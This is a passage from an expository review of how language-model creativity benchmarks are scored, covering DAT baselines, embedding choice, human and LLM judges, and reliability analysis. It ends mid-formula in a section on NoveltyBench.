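Randomly drawn words score well because each is chosen independently of the others, so "dog" is no more likely than "dogma" to follow "cat". People can't easily choose words this way, so those who score well have probably overcome their habitual associations by other means. A language model can behave more randomly, for instance at a higher temperature, which changes how it picks words but not what it has learned. Chen and Ding found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased the scores of every model except GPT-4. Nakajima and colleagues found no consistent effect of temperature in their newer models, so randomness doesn't explain every high score. But when one model outscores another, we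 can't tell from the scores whether it makes more remote connections or just chooses words more randomly.

The greedy program creates a different difficulty because it systematically does what the scoring rule rewards. A language model, which also learns which words occur together, may do the same internally. A child's speed at long multiplication is some evidence of their grasp of arithmetic, but a pocket calculator's speed is not evidence that it understands numbers better than the child. Similarly, a DAT score of 92 is good evidence that a model can find words that are far apart, but poor evidence that it can connect distant ideas in a way that makes sense.

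Defenders of the DAT can reasonably reply that the random baseline was unfair. The models were told not to use specialised vocabulary, while the baseline drew nouns from all of WordNet, which contains many technical terms. Rare words tend to raise DAT scores, and their embeddings are unstable because they are learned from few examples. Chen and Ding measured rarity by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's frequency, and found that it rose with the DAT score among both people and random lists. After they adjusted for surprisal, GPT-4 still beat the average person but lost much of its lead. A baseline drawn only from common nouns would be fairer and might well score lower. But an automatic scorer that rewards obscure words also gives models undue credit for using them.

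The other reply, which is correct, is that testing a program outside the population of interest gives no evidence about differences within it. Models with higher DAT scores could still write better stories, even though a random noun generator can't write one, and Schapiro and colleagues did find such a correlation. The baselines show only that researchers have to test for the correlation instead of assuming it.

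### The Conditional DAT

Nakajima and colleagues revised the DAT to account for appropriateness. Their Conditional DAT requires all ten nouns to relate to a cue word. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash answered *fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation, aggregate, coalition, relationship* and *inclusion*.

Novelty is the ordinary DAT formula, applied to the first seven valid nouns. To score appropriateness, the researchers add one to the cosine between each noun and the cue, average the results and multiply by 100, so three nouns with cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would score 140. They then apply what they call a gate, which a model passes if its lists have higher average appropriateness across 539 cues than random nouns do, and the difference is statistically significant at the 0.001 level. They rank the models that pass by novelty alone.

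The random nouns would fail this gate, so the test excludes the program that beat every model on the original DAT. The ranking also changed, with smaller, faster models generally scoring higher than larger ones. The larger models gave words that fitted the cue better but were more similar to each other. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning and safety training make large models more conservative, though they say that only controlled experiments could confirm this.

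#### Does the repair work?

Every model passed the gate at every temperature, and even the weakest result was about two standard deviations above the random nouns. The gate is lenient. With roughly 500 lists on each side, a test at the 0.001 level can detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a model whose words were barely related to the cue could pass. Once a model passes, fitting the cue better does not raise its score. In practice, the ranking therefore came from a plain DAT score on a slightly different prompt, and it favoured models that strayed furthest from the cue.

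Schapiro and colleagues ran a smaller version with 50 cues and temperatures up to 2.0, in which the gate did have some effect. Qwen3 14B failed at all three temperatures, although its novelty score before the gate, 73.9, was among the highest. Several other models lost points because they failed at some temperatures. The smaller models led less consistently, as the scores for OpenAI's models show.

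| Family | Full-size model | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 71.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | 69.8 | 68.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 63.2 |

GPT-4o mini scored five points higher than GPT-4o, but in the two newest model families the largest model scored highest and the smallest lowest. So smaller models are not generally more creative, even in this narrow sense.

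A more basic weakness is that both scores come from the same embeddings. Suppose each noun has a cosine of *a* to the cue and the nouns have nothing else in common. Any two of them then have a cosine of *a*² to each other. If *a* is 0.4, appropriateness is 140 and novelty is 84. If *a* is 0.5, appropriateness rises to 150 and novelty falls to 75. Words that are all close to the cue can't be far from each other, whether a person or a model chooses them. Nakajima and colleagues found that no model did best on both measures and looked for the reason in how companies train large models. Training may contribute, but some of the trade-off follows from how the scores are calculated.

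Using the same embeddings to score novelty and check appropriateness also lets errors through. If the embeddings wrongly place a rare word far from everything, that word raises a list's novelty and lowers its appropriateness, but the model isn't penalized for the lower appropriateness as long as the list still passes the gate. Having people judge whether the words fit the cue, or at least using different embeddings for that step, would catch some of these cases.

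The human data are too thin to settle what a good balance looks like. Eleven people from the researchers' lab and personal networks wrote 99 usable lists for 70 of the cues. All of them lived in the Netherlands and had at least a master's degree, and nine were native speakers of Dutch, although the test was in English. For 29 cues, two people each wrote a list. Agreement between the two lists was modest for appropriateness, at 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it was −0.03 for novelty. The novelty of a list therefore depended on who wrote it and hardly at all on the cue. Nakajima and colleagues report that the smaller models came closer to people's novelty scores, but they rightly describe the comparison as exploratory.

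They also didn't try a greedy program on the Conditional DAT, though one would be easy to write. It would search the nouns whose cosine similarity to the cue is just high enough to pass the gate, and pick those furthest from each other. It would probably score very well, since it can look up the numbers that both the gate and the novelty score use. The test keeps out random words, but there is no reason to think it keeps out this kind of optimisation.

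### Which embeddings?

A fixed table makes scores comparable only if everyone uses the same table, and researchers use several. CAP's *Divergent Association Task Scoring*, a scoring page at Penn State, recommends GloVe for English and S-DAT for all other languages. Haase and colleagues (2025) introduced S-DAT and tested it in eleven languages. *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity*, a study of people, scored the DAT with Word2vec. Nakajima and colleagues preferred Sentence-BERT because word frequency affected its scores less than GloVe's, and Schapiro and colleagues averaged GloVe, Sentence-BERT and FastText. Hou and colleagues used GloVe but did not multiply the scores by 100, and their prompt asked for words that are "as irrelevant from each other as possible".

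The choice of embedding model often makes only a moderate difference. Chen and Ding found that scores from Word2vec and FastText correlated with GloVe's at 0.82 and 0.91. When Nakajima and colleagues ranked their 15 models on the original DAT, the rankings from GloVe and Sentence-BERT correlated at 0.73, low enough that individual models could rank quite differently under the two. On the Conditional DAT, the rankings from GloVe, FastText and Sentence-BERT correlated more closely, at 0.87 to 0.96.

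BERT, an older language model from which Sentence-BERT descends, produced a ranking that didn't correlate significantly with any of the others (correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.28). This is probably because BERT's embeddings are concentrated in a few directions, so the cosine between two words depends less on their meanings. A researcher who chose BERT would have published a quite different ranking and couldn't have detected the problem from the scores alone.

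The choice of embedding model can also change a study's conclusions. Schapiro and colleagues asked whether the DAT predicts EQ-Bench writing scores beyond what general capability predicts. The correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant with GloVe, but 0.52 and clearly significant with Sentence-BERT.

The AUT has the same difficulty. In Beaty and Johnson's second study, three raters scored uses for a box. Distances from the embeddings built on school textbooks and literary works barely correlated with the raters' scores (−0.06 to 0.06), while the best of the five sets of embeddings reached 0.35 to 0.54 on the same answers. Beaty, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task*, recommend combining several embeddings, much as one would combine the scores of several judges. They also found that the method suits some objects better than others. From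 46 objects they selected 13, including a brick, a sock and a candle, that gave acceptably consistent scores, and they advise against compound names such as "guitar string".

Combining embeddings reduces the influence of any single bad set, but it can't remove a fault they all share. They all represent words by the contexts in which those words appear, so none can distinguish a clever use for a brick from an irrelevant one. Open Scoring's *Semantic Scoring*, the page of a University of Denver scoring service, calls semantic distance well validated for research on divergent thinking, but now recommends scoring with a language model for most purposes because the model's scores agree better with those of human raters.

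### Baselines with no creativity in them

Any creativity benchmark should report the scores of a few uncreative procedures for comparison. For a semantic-distance test, these should include random nouns from the whole dictionary, random common nouns, and a greedy program that uses the scoring rule to choose words. The benchmark could also report how models score when prompted to maximise the result. If the random nouns score as high as the best models, the test rewards randomness. If only the greedy program does, the test can still distinguish models from random choice, but a high score might come from optimising for the scoring rule.

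Including such rows costs very little. Schapiro and colleagues spent about $150 on their entire study of 55 models and ran all the embedding calculations on one laptop. If a benchmark leaves these rows out, readers can't judge how good a score of 85 is.

The right baseline depends on the scoring rule. On the Creativity Index, random dictionary words would score almost perfectly, because few five-word sequences among them would also appear on the web. On an AUT scored by distance from the object, a program could score well by answering "hippo" when asked for uses of a brick. If people or models judge the answers instead, random words would do badly, and a harder baseline to beat would be a program that gives the same short list of uses, such as planter, lamp and percussion instrument, for every object.

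Beating all of these baselines is a minimum requirement, but it doesn't establish that a score measures creativity, because a model could beat them through general capability alone. Failing to beat them is more informative. A random draw outscored every model on the DAT with Sentence-BERT, so ranking those models by that score can't support the claim that the top one was the most creative.

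## Scoring by human judges and by language models

Scoring by semantic distance rates "hippo" as a highly original use for a brick. A human judge would reject that answer, and can also assess things that word distances miss, such as whether a story's ending works. But human judges are slow and expensive, and they often disagree, so many benchmarks of creative writing and research ideas use LLM judges. The validity of the LLM judges' scores depends on how closely they match human judgments, and on whose judgments those are.

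### Amabile's technique

Psychologists usually have human judges score creativity with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile published in 1982. To avoid arguments over definitions, she treated a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is.

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, applied the method to poems. They gave 205 students about ten minutes to write a haiku on a science-fiction theme, then recruited ten published poets as judges. Each poet worked alone and received the poems in a different random order. The researchers gave the poets no training or definition of creativity and did not ask them to explain their ratings. The poets first sorted the poems into low, medium and high, then reread them and rated each one from 1 to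 6, with roughly equal numbers at each level. The researchers then calculated how closely the poets agreed. If agreement reaches the usual minimum of 0.70, the average rating becomes the poem's creativity score.

*A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), a review of the method, explains that for any new kind of task, Amabile recommended having judges also rate qualities such as technical execution and aesthetic appeal. Researchers can then check whether the judges distinguish these qualities from creativity. Not all researchers do this, and their panels and rating scales also vary. The review cites panels of as few as two judges and as many as 134, and scales of three to ten points.

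Judges rate each work relative to the others in the set. Baer points out that a poem might look highly creative among pedestrian ones and ordinary among better ones, so ratings by different judges of different sets can't be compared. This is a serious limitation for a benchmark that adds new models every month. If one panel rates model A's stories in March and another rates model B's in September, their ratings can't be used to compare the two models unless both panels also rated some of the same stories.

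### How agreement adds up

Averaging over more judges makes a score more reliable even if the judges agree no better. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at *r* on average, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha instead, treating judges as if they were tasks, which gives much the same figure.

Kaufman and colleagues also had 106 students rate the poems. Alpha was higher for the students (0.94) than for the poets (0.83) because there were ten times as many students. Based on these alphas, two students' ratings correlated at only about 0.12 on average, and two poets' at about 0.33. The researchers calculated that a panel of ten students would have reached an alpha of only 0.58, well short of the minimum.

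Alpha can also be high when judges differ in strictness. If one judge always gives two points more than another, their ratings are perfectly consistent, although they disagree about every poem. Some versions of the intraclass correlation count such differences as disagreement and others ignore them, and Cseh and Jeffries note that many researchers fail to distinguish between the versions.

Raters can differ a good deal in strictness. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, paid people on an online marketplace to rate 2,091 answers from 80 test-takers. On the AUT, differences in raters' strictness accounted for 27% of the variation in scores, and differences between test-takers accounted for 24%. On questions such as what would happen if nobody needed to sleep, the figures were 57% and 11%. The raters still put the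 test-takers in much the same order, so differences in strictness do no harm if every rater scores everyone. They would distort a ranking if one group of raters scored some models and another group scored the rest.

### Poets and students

Baer argues that the technique is valid only with expert judges, or with others whose ratings closely match the experts'. The poem study supports his view. The students' average ratings correlated with the poets' at only 0.22, so the two sets share about 5% of their variance. The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09.

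Other comparisons found a smaller gap between experts and novices. When Kaufman, Baer and a colleague ran a similar study with short stories, the correlation between the two groups was 0.71. Baer reports correlations of 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories between adult experts and teenagers whom a summer programme had chosen for their writing. Cseh and Jeffries cite work in which people with intermediate knowledge could replace experts as judges on a writing task but not on an engineering design task. So the gap seems to depend on how much knowledge the work requires and how much the judges have.

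Hass and colleagues argue that judging a list of uses for a brick shouldn't take expertise, because writing one doesn't. Their rating scale asked how obvious or imaginative each answer was, and avoided the word "creativity" because people have idiosyncratic ideas of what it means. Their position is reasonable for the AUT, since nobody is a professional at it. Baer is less sure who the right judges would be, but he allows that an argument could be made for novices. His requirement that judges be experts is harder to set aside for poems or chemistry proposals.

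Neither high agreement nor expertise makes the ratings valid. Ten judges who all prefer longer poems will agree closely, but their average rating will partly measure length. Film fans may agree with one another as closely as members of the Directors' Guild do, yet the two groups may choose different films. The fans may be better at judging which film will sell more tickets. Kaufman and colleagues add that experts can apply inappropriate standards or misunderstand their instructions.

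Training judges raises their agreement, but Baer objects that the agreement then shows little more than that they can follow directions. Any validity the ratings have comes from the person who wrote the directions. The objection is stronger for an LLM judge, which may receive a page of scoring instructions and can be set up to give nearly the same score every time, since this consistency shows only that the scoring is stable.

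### Language models trained on human ratings

The best evidence for LLM judges comes from models trained for one narrow task. Organisciak, Acar and colleagues introduced one such scorer, OCSAI, in *Beyond Semantic Distance* (2023). They made it by further training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on 27,217 AUT answers that people had rated. Open Scoring reports a correlation of 0.81 between OCSAI's scores and human ratings. Semantic distance reached only 0.20 in the same line of research. Two human raters in Olson and colleagues' study agreed on originality at between 0.64 and 0.89, so OCSAI matched human ratings about as well as another person would.

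Much of the scorers' ability to match human ratings carries over to languages other than English. *Scoring German alternate uses items applying large-language models* (Saretzki et al., 2025) compared three scorers on about 50,000 German answers from eight studies. OCSAI agreed best with the human raters, followed by GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, and then CLAUS, which was trained on answers in 12 languages. Translating the answers into English first did not consistently improve agreement. Scorers trained on short stories have also predicted human originality ratings across 11 languages, with correlations of 0.72 or higher.

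Language models can also screen out answers that aren't uses at all, which has to be done before anyone rates originality. In *ChatGPT as a Competent Enough Judge in Validating Responses*, six people made this decision for 1,245 AUT answers and were unanimous on only 58% of them. ChatGPT's decisions aligned well with the group's.

People wrote all the answers in the German comparison, but agreement between human and LLM judges drops when models write the answers. In Domanti and colleagues' study, two trained raters scored uses for a shoe and a fork. OCSAI's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59 on the students' answers but at only 0.28 on the whole collection, most of which ChatGPT-4o had written. The three LLM judges, OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o, correlated with one another at between 0.61 and 0.77, which is higher than OCSAI's correlation with the raters. Agreement among LLM judges therefore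 doesn't prove that their scores are accurate.

Part of this drop may be statistical. The raters gave 98% of ChatGPT-4o's answers a score of 2 or less out of 5, and when scores vary that little, even a good judge's scores can't correlate highly with them. But that wouldn't explain why all three judges scored the model above even the more original students until the researchers removed the extra detail from its answers. Domanti and colleagues also cite Tang and colleagues, who found that OCSAI overrated answers that people had written with ChatGPT's help, and that the advantage shrank considerably after they adjusted for length. A scorer trained on human answers has probably learned features that accompany good ideas in human writing, but that a model can produce without a good idea.

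### Two hundred stories

Tutone and colleagues tested an LLM judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, without training it on human creativity ratings. The stories came from forum users and five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A group of 115 people, from professors to laypeople, scored the stories for creativity and ten other qualities. The judge rated the same stories, and both rated them without information about who had written them. The judge scored each quality in a separate request, so that a high mark for fluent prose could not affect its mark for originality. The table shows average scores for five of the qualities.

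| Quality | People, human stories | People, model stories | LLM judge, human stories | LLM judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People's ratings differed significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and favoured the models on both. The judge favoured the models on all 11. It gave every model story a perfect score for creativity, originality, value and three other qualities, so a benchmark that used these scores could not have ranked the five models.

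The judge, Llama, had not written any of the stories, so it was not favouring its own work. It seems to have preferred machine-written prose in general. People's creativity ratings also correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, whereas the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise.

On the human-written stories, where the judge's scores did vary, Tutone and colleagues compared its ranking with people's. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often two rankings put a pair of stories in the same order. The correlation for creativity was 0.23. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings agreed on the order of about 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, while for surprise it was 0.01, no better than guessing.

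The judge's rank correlation of 0.23 is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because the human ratings are unreliable too. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average. If two readers of these stories agreed about as well as the ten poets did, the formula for averaging judges gives the average ratings a reliability of 0.52. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with them at only about 0.72, the square root of 0.52. If the readers agreed only as well as the students did, that limit falls to 0.48. A rank correlation of 0.23 corresponds very roughly to an ordinary correlation of 0.35, so the judge may have achieved between half and three-quarters of the highest possible correlation.

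Random error in people's ratings can't explain the perfect scores, because it wouldn't produce a consistent preference for one group of stories. Two other features of the study limit the result. First, readers could choose English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, which may have removed some of what made them distinctive. Second, the researchers tested only one model as a judge, Llama 3.3, an older open model they chose so that others could repeat the work.

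Automatic measures did no better. The Creativity Index was almost unrelated to people's creativity ratings. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was slightly higher in stories that people found less effective. The strongest positive correlation between any automatic measure and any human rating was 0.29, for repetitive grammar and ratings of elaboration.

### Measures that disagree

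Scoring methods that measure the same thing should at least agree on which of two groups of texts is more creative. Lu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* by comparing film and story plots written by people with plots written by models, unconventional solutions to practical problems with conventional ones, and accepted papers at a machine-learning conference with rejected ones. They counted the first group in each pair as the more creative one, and the table gives its score first.

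| Measure | Plots | Solutions | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a stock sentence pattern | 77% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 55% / 63% |

No measure separated all three pairs. Model-written plots used stock patterns far more often than human ones, typically one in which meeting someone changes a character's life. Among the solutions, though, the unconventional ones had more stock patterns. The LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did best overall and rated human plots higher than model plots. So LLM judges don't always prefer machine writing, and their preferences may depend on the judge, the scoring instructions or the texts.

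Lu and colleagues stress that the judge did little better than chance at sorting individual texts, with 51% accuracy on plots and 54% on papers. The accuracy on plots was low partly because of their cutoff. They counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, and just three of the 300 plots, all by people, qualified. Since the group averages differ by about one standard deviation, a lower cutoff would have sorted the plots considerably better.

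Their other findings are harder to dismiss. When they asked the judge whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", its two verdicts were contradictory for about 20% of the solutions. Three runs on the same text agreed only 40% of the time. On papers, the judge's contribution scores correlated with the human reviewers' at 0.16, and the best model they tried reached 0.23. Their labels are also imperfect, because a conference may reject an original paper for other reasons. They tried to control for this by grouping papers with similar soundness and presentation scores.

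### Benchmarks that rest on a judge

EQ-Bench Creative Writing avoids the problem of perfect scores because its Claude judge compares stories in pairs and must choose one. All the contestants are models, so a general bias toward machine prose gives none of them an advantage. A bias toward the style of particular models, including other Claude models, would still distort the ranking. Readers could estimate this distortion if the leaderboard also showed rankings by judge models from two or three other companies.

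Chatbot Arena's creative-writing ranking is based on users' votes, so it is good evidence of what those users prefer, but it doesn't show what a panel of novelists would choose.

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024) turned the four Torrance measures into 14 yes-or-no questions about a story, called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Ten creative writers applied them to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by models. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals'. When language models answered the same questions, no model's answers correlated positively with the writers', so detailed questions did not make the LLM judges agree with experts. These models date from 2023, and later ones may well judge better, but a benchmark that uses a newer judge still has to show this by comparing its answers with writers'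 answers.

The writers saw a wide gap between people's stories and models' stories, but the readers in the Tutone study saw almost none. The Tutone study used newer models, its human stories came from an internet forum, and its readers weren't professional writers. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

A high originality score for a research idea shows at most that the idea seemed new to the judges, whether they are language models, as in LiveIdeaBench, or human experts. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto reported that specialists rated a model's ideas as more novel than ideas written by other specialists. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing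 work or borrowed heavily from it, and the original papers' authors confirmed these cases.

Plagiarism software was poor at catching these copies because the models had copied the methods but changed the wording. The Creativity Index would presumably miss them too. A benchmark of research ideas therefore needs someone to search the literature for each highly rated proposal and name the closest earlier paper. Specialists could then judge whether the difference between the two has any value.

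### When a language model may replace the raters

Baer requires novices' ratings to closely match those of suitable experts, and it is fair to require the same of an LLM judge. Benchmark designers first have to decide whose opinion the judge should reproduce, such as poets' or ordinary readers'. That group then has to rate a sample of the benchmark's own material, including work by current models. OCSAI's correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of people's uses for objects is not evidence that it can score a model's short stories.

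A fair test compares the LLM judge with a single human rater, an idea Calderon, Reichart and Dror develop in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Suppose five poets rate 200 poems. Researchers set one poet aside and measure how well that poet's ratings match the average of the other four. They then measure how well the LLM judge's ratings match the same average, and repeat both steps for each poet. If poets' ratings correlate with each other at 0.33, as in the haiku study, one poet's ratings should correlate with the average of four others at about 0.47. A judge that reaches 0.47 matches the other poets' ratings as well as another poet would, so requiring 0.81 would be unreasonable.

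A judge can pass this test, ranking the poems well within each group, and still favour one group. Suppose its ratings match the poets' except that it adds half a point to every model poem. It could rank models against each other but not against people. Researchers should therefore calculate the average difference between the judge's ratings and people's separately for human writers and for each model family.

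A judge's biases matter more as a benchmark grows. Random errors largely cancel out over a hundred stories per model, so a judge that is mediocre on single stories may still rank models accurately. A bias towards ornate prose doesn't cancel out, and adding stories only makes the ornate model's unearned lead more statistically certain.

Researchers can easily test a language-model judge for some biases without human raters. They can shorten the answers, reverse the order in which the judge sees two stories, and change "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question. If the ranking changes, the judge is not yet ready to replace human raters.

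Collecting the human ratings is practical on this scale. If ten people each spend three minutes on each of 200 stories, they need 100 hours in total, and the language-model judge can then score thousands more. But the check needs repeating, on a smaller sample, whenever the judge or the models being tested change, because new models may write in a style that neither the judge nor the raters have seen, and developers may have trained them on the verdicts of a similar judge.

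## Checking that the score repeats, and whether a model's answers vary

Even with an unbiased judge, a model's score will vary from run to run because its answers vary. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave 14 models the DAT 100 times each and converted every score to a percentile among 8,907 people. Individual lists ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. GPT-4.5 averaged about the 75th, but six of its 100 lists scored below the 50th, so a benchmark that ran it only once could have drawn one of those six.

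This variation is error to someone ranking models, who can average it out, but it is useful to someone who wants many different ideas from a model. Error and variety need to be measured separately, and how to measure the error depends on where the variation comes from.

### Splitting the error

Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error. Generalisability theory splits the error by source, such as raters, questions or occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. It is used to estimate how far a score would carry over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the method, describes a generalisability study, which estimates how much variance each source contributes, followed by a decision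 study, which uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

Three variances matter when a benchmark ranks models. Vm is the variance of the models' true averages, which the benchmark is trying to detect. Vmp measures how much the models' standing changes from prompt to prompt, for example because one model is good at uses for a brick and poor at uses for a shoe. Ve measures how much a score changes when the same model answers the same prompt again. The difficulty of the prompts drops out because every model answers the same ones. With p prompts and s samples of each,

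Reliability = Vm / (Vm + Vmp/p + Ve/(p × s))

Suppose Vm is 0.04, Vmp is 0.20 and Ve is 0.60.

| Design | Answers per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, once each | 10 | 0.33 |
| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 50 prompts, once each | 50 | 0.71 |
| 50 prompts, 4 times each | 200 | 0.85 |

Fifty answers spread over fifty prompts give a more reliable score than a thousand answers spread over ten. Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the last term, so with ten prompts the reliability cannot exceed 0.04/0.06, or 0.67.

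For a fixed number of answers, using each prompt once always gives the most reliable ranking. Repeats are still useful, partly because a new prompt can be expensive. Each new object for the AUT, for instance, needs its own reference sample if the benchmark scores rarity. Repeats are also the only way to separate Vmp from Ve. In the last design, the variance among a model's four answers to one prompt estimates Ve. Once the researcher has removed each model's and each prompt's overall average, the variance of the four-answer averages across prompts estimates Vmp + Ve/4, which is 0.35. Subtracting Ve/4, which is 0.15, gives a Vmp of 0.20.

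The plastic-bottle experiment provides real figures, but only for ten wordings of one task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* reports that the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, the wording for 36%, the combination of model and wording for 12%, and differences between repeated answers to the same wording for 11%. If the ten wordings are a fair sample of acceptable ones, the formula gives a reliability of 0.64 for a ranking from one wording used once. Using that wording thousands of times would raise the reliability only to 0.77, while using all ten wordings once each would raise it to 0.95.

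A claim about a level, such as an average above 4 out of 5, is harder to support than a ranking. The 36% then counts as error too, because a different wording would have raised or lowered every model's score. With a single wording and unlimited samples, the reliability of such a claim is only 0.46.

LLM judges add another source of error. Suppose the models' standing also depends on which judge scores them, with a variance of 0.02. With one judge, the reliability of the fifty-prompt design then drops from 0.85 to 0.60, and neither more stories nor more samples can remove the error the judge adds. Four judges would raise it to 0.77. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses calculations like these outside creativity research, to decide whether an audit of the brands that chatbots recommend needs more repeated queries, more models or both.

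### Retesting people and models

Limited evidence suggests that people's DAT scores are fairly stable. The two-week retest correlation was 0.73 with one list on each occasion, and Nakajima and colleagues call the test's retest reliability high. For the AUT, the choice of object is the bigger problem. If people's fluency on two objects correlates at 0.35, the middle of Barbot's range, a test with one object has a reliability of 0.35 and a test with ten objects has a reliability of 0.84.

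Haase and colleagues did not publish a retest correlation for models, but their averages and standard deviations imply a reliability of about 0.58 for a single DAT list and 0.99 for an average of 100 lists. A single list is therefore probably a worse guide to a model's standing than to a person's, although the comparison is rough because reliability depends on how much the people or models in the sample differ.

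The 0.99 applies to one wording of the prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that agreement between repeated runs supports a conclusion only about the prompt being repeated. Haase and colleagues reran all the tests with a prompt that was the same except that it didn't name the Divergent Association Task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from the 78th percentile to the 49th, and its rank from fourth to seventh. The standard error of each average was under two points, so more runs would not have closed the gap. Most models changed much less, and the 14 averages under the two wordings correlate at about 0.90.

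Wording mattered more on the AUT. One prompt asked for practical and feasible uses, and the other for creative ones, however silly or strange. GPT-4o came twelfth of the 14 models with the practical prompt and first with the creative prompt, while Mistral Nemo went from first to eighth. This is a little unfair as a test of stability because the prompts ask for different kinds of uses, but both ask for "creative alternative uses", and either could have appeared in a published benchmark as *the* AUT.

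#### Temperature

Nakajima and colleagues found that temperature had no consistent effect on DAT scores between 0.5 and 1.5, although raising it should make a model's answers more varied. Some model families scored higher as the temperature rose and others scored lower. Some did not support 1.5 or produced unreadable answers at that setting.

Temperature seems to affect rankings less than scores. Schapiro and colleagues ranked their models at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and the rankings from different temperatures correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 on the DAT and at 0.82 to 0.89 on the Conditional DAT. A benchmark that tests every model at the same temperature is therefore probably adequate for broad comparisons, but not for deciding between two models with similar scores.

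#### The model behind the name

A score may not repeat because the developer has changed the model behind a name without telling anyone. Two of the names Haase and colleagues used, "Grok-2-latest" and "Gemini-pro", do not identify a fixed version. The researchers logged each model's version and the dates of their tests, which every benchmark should do at a minimum.

In their best-known result, Haase and colleagues measured an average DAT score of 77.34 for GPT-4o in February 2025 and concluded that performance had fallen substantially since 2023, when other researchers had measured 84.56 for GPT-4. But Schapiro and colleagues later measured GPT-4o at 84.47, also with GloVe embeddings. Unlike the 2025 prompt, theirs did not ban technical vocabulary, and they included higher temperatures. Two studies of a model with the same name therefore differ by about as much as the supposed decline, and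 nobody can tell how much of either gap comes from the model.

On the AUT, by contrast, the score rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3.67 in 2025. This rise was very large, at 1.4 standard deviations, but Haase and colleagues treat it as no change because it was not statistically significant. It apparently failed the test because the 2023 data covered only five objects, so having too few prompts may have hidden an improvement.

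Benchmarks change as well. The maintainer of the Mazur creative-writing leaderboard, in which several LLM judges score short stories, regraded the stories with a new set of judges and later replaced absolute scores with pairwise comparisons. Schapiro and colleagues had to use a frozen copy of the old leaderboard to get scores for enough models. If maintainers save every answer, they can rescore old models with new judges, but they cannot get new answers from a model that its developer has withdrawn.

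### Scoring the variety of answers

A model's answers can vary even when its scores don't. A model that named ten completely new nouns every time and always scored 80 would have a Ve of zero, so the reliability formula would give it the same result as a model that repeated one list scoring 80. A measure of distributional creativity therefore has to compare the answers themselves.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model's answers vary by counting the distinct ones. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, took 1,000 more from real conversations with ChatGPT, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1. Two answers count as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one answer. A small language model, trained on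 1,000 pairs the researchers labelled by hand, classifies answers as the same or different. The first score is the number of distinct answers out of ten.

The second score, utility, also takes quality into account. It assumes that after each answer a user asks for another with probability q, which the researchers set to 0.8. A repeated answer is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality uᵢ, which an automatic scorer rates from 1 to 10. For k answers,

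Utility = (1 − q)/(1 − qᵏ) × Σ qⁱ⁻¹uᵢ, summed over the answers that are new

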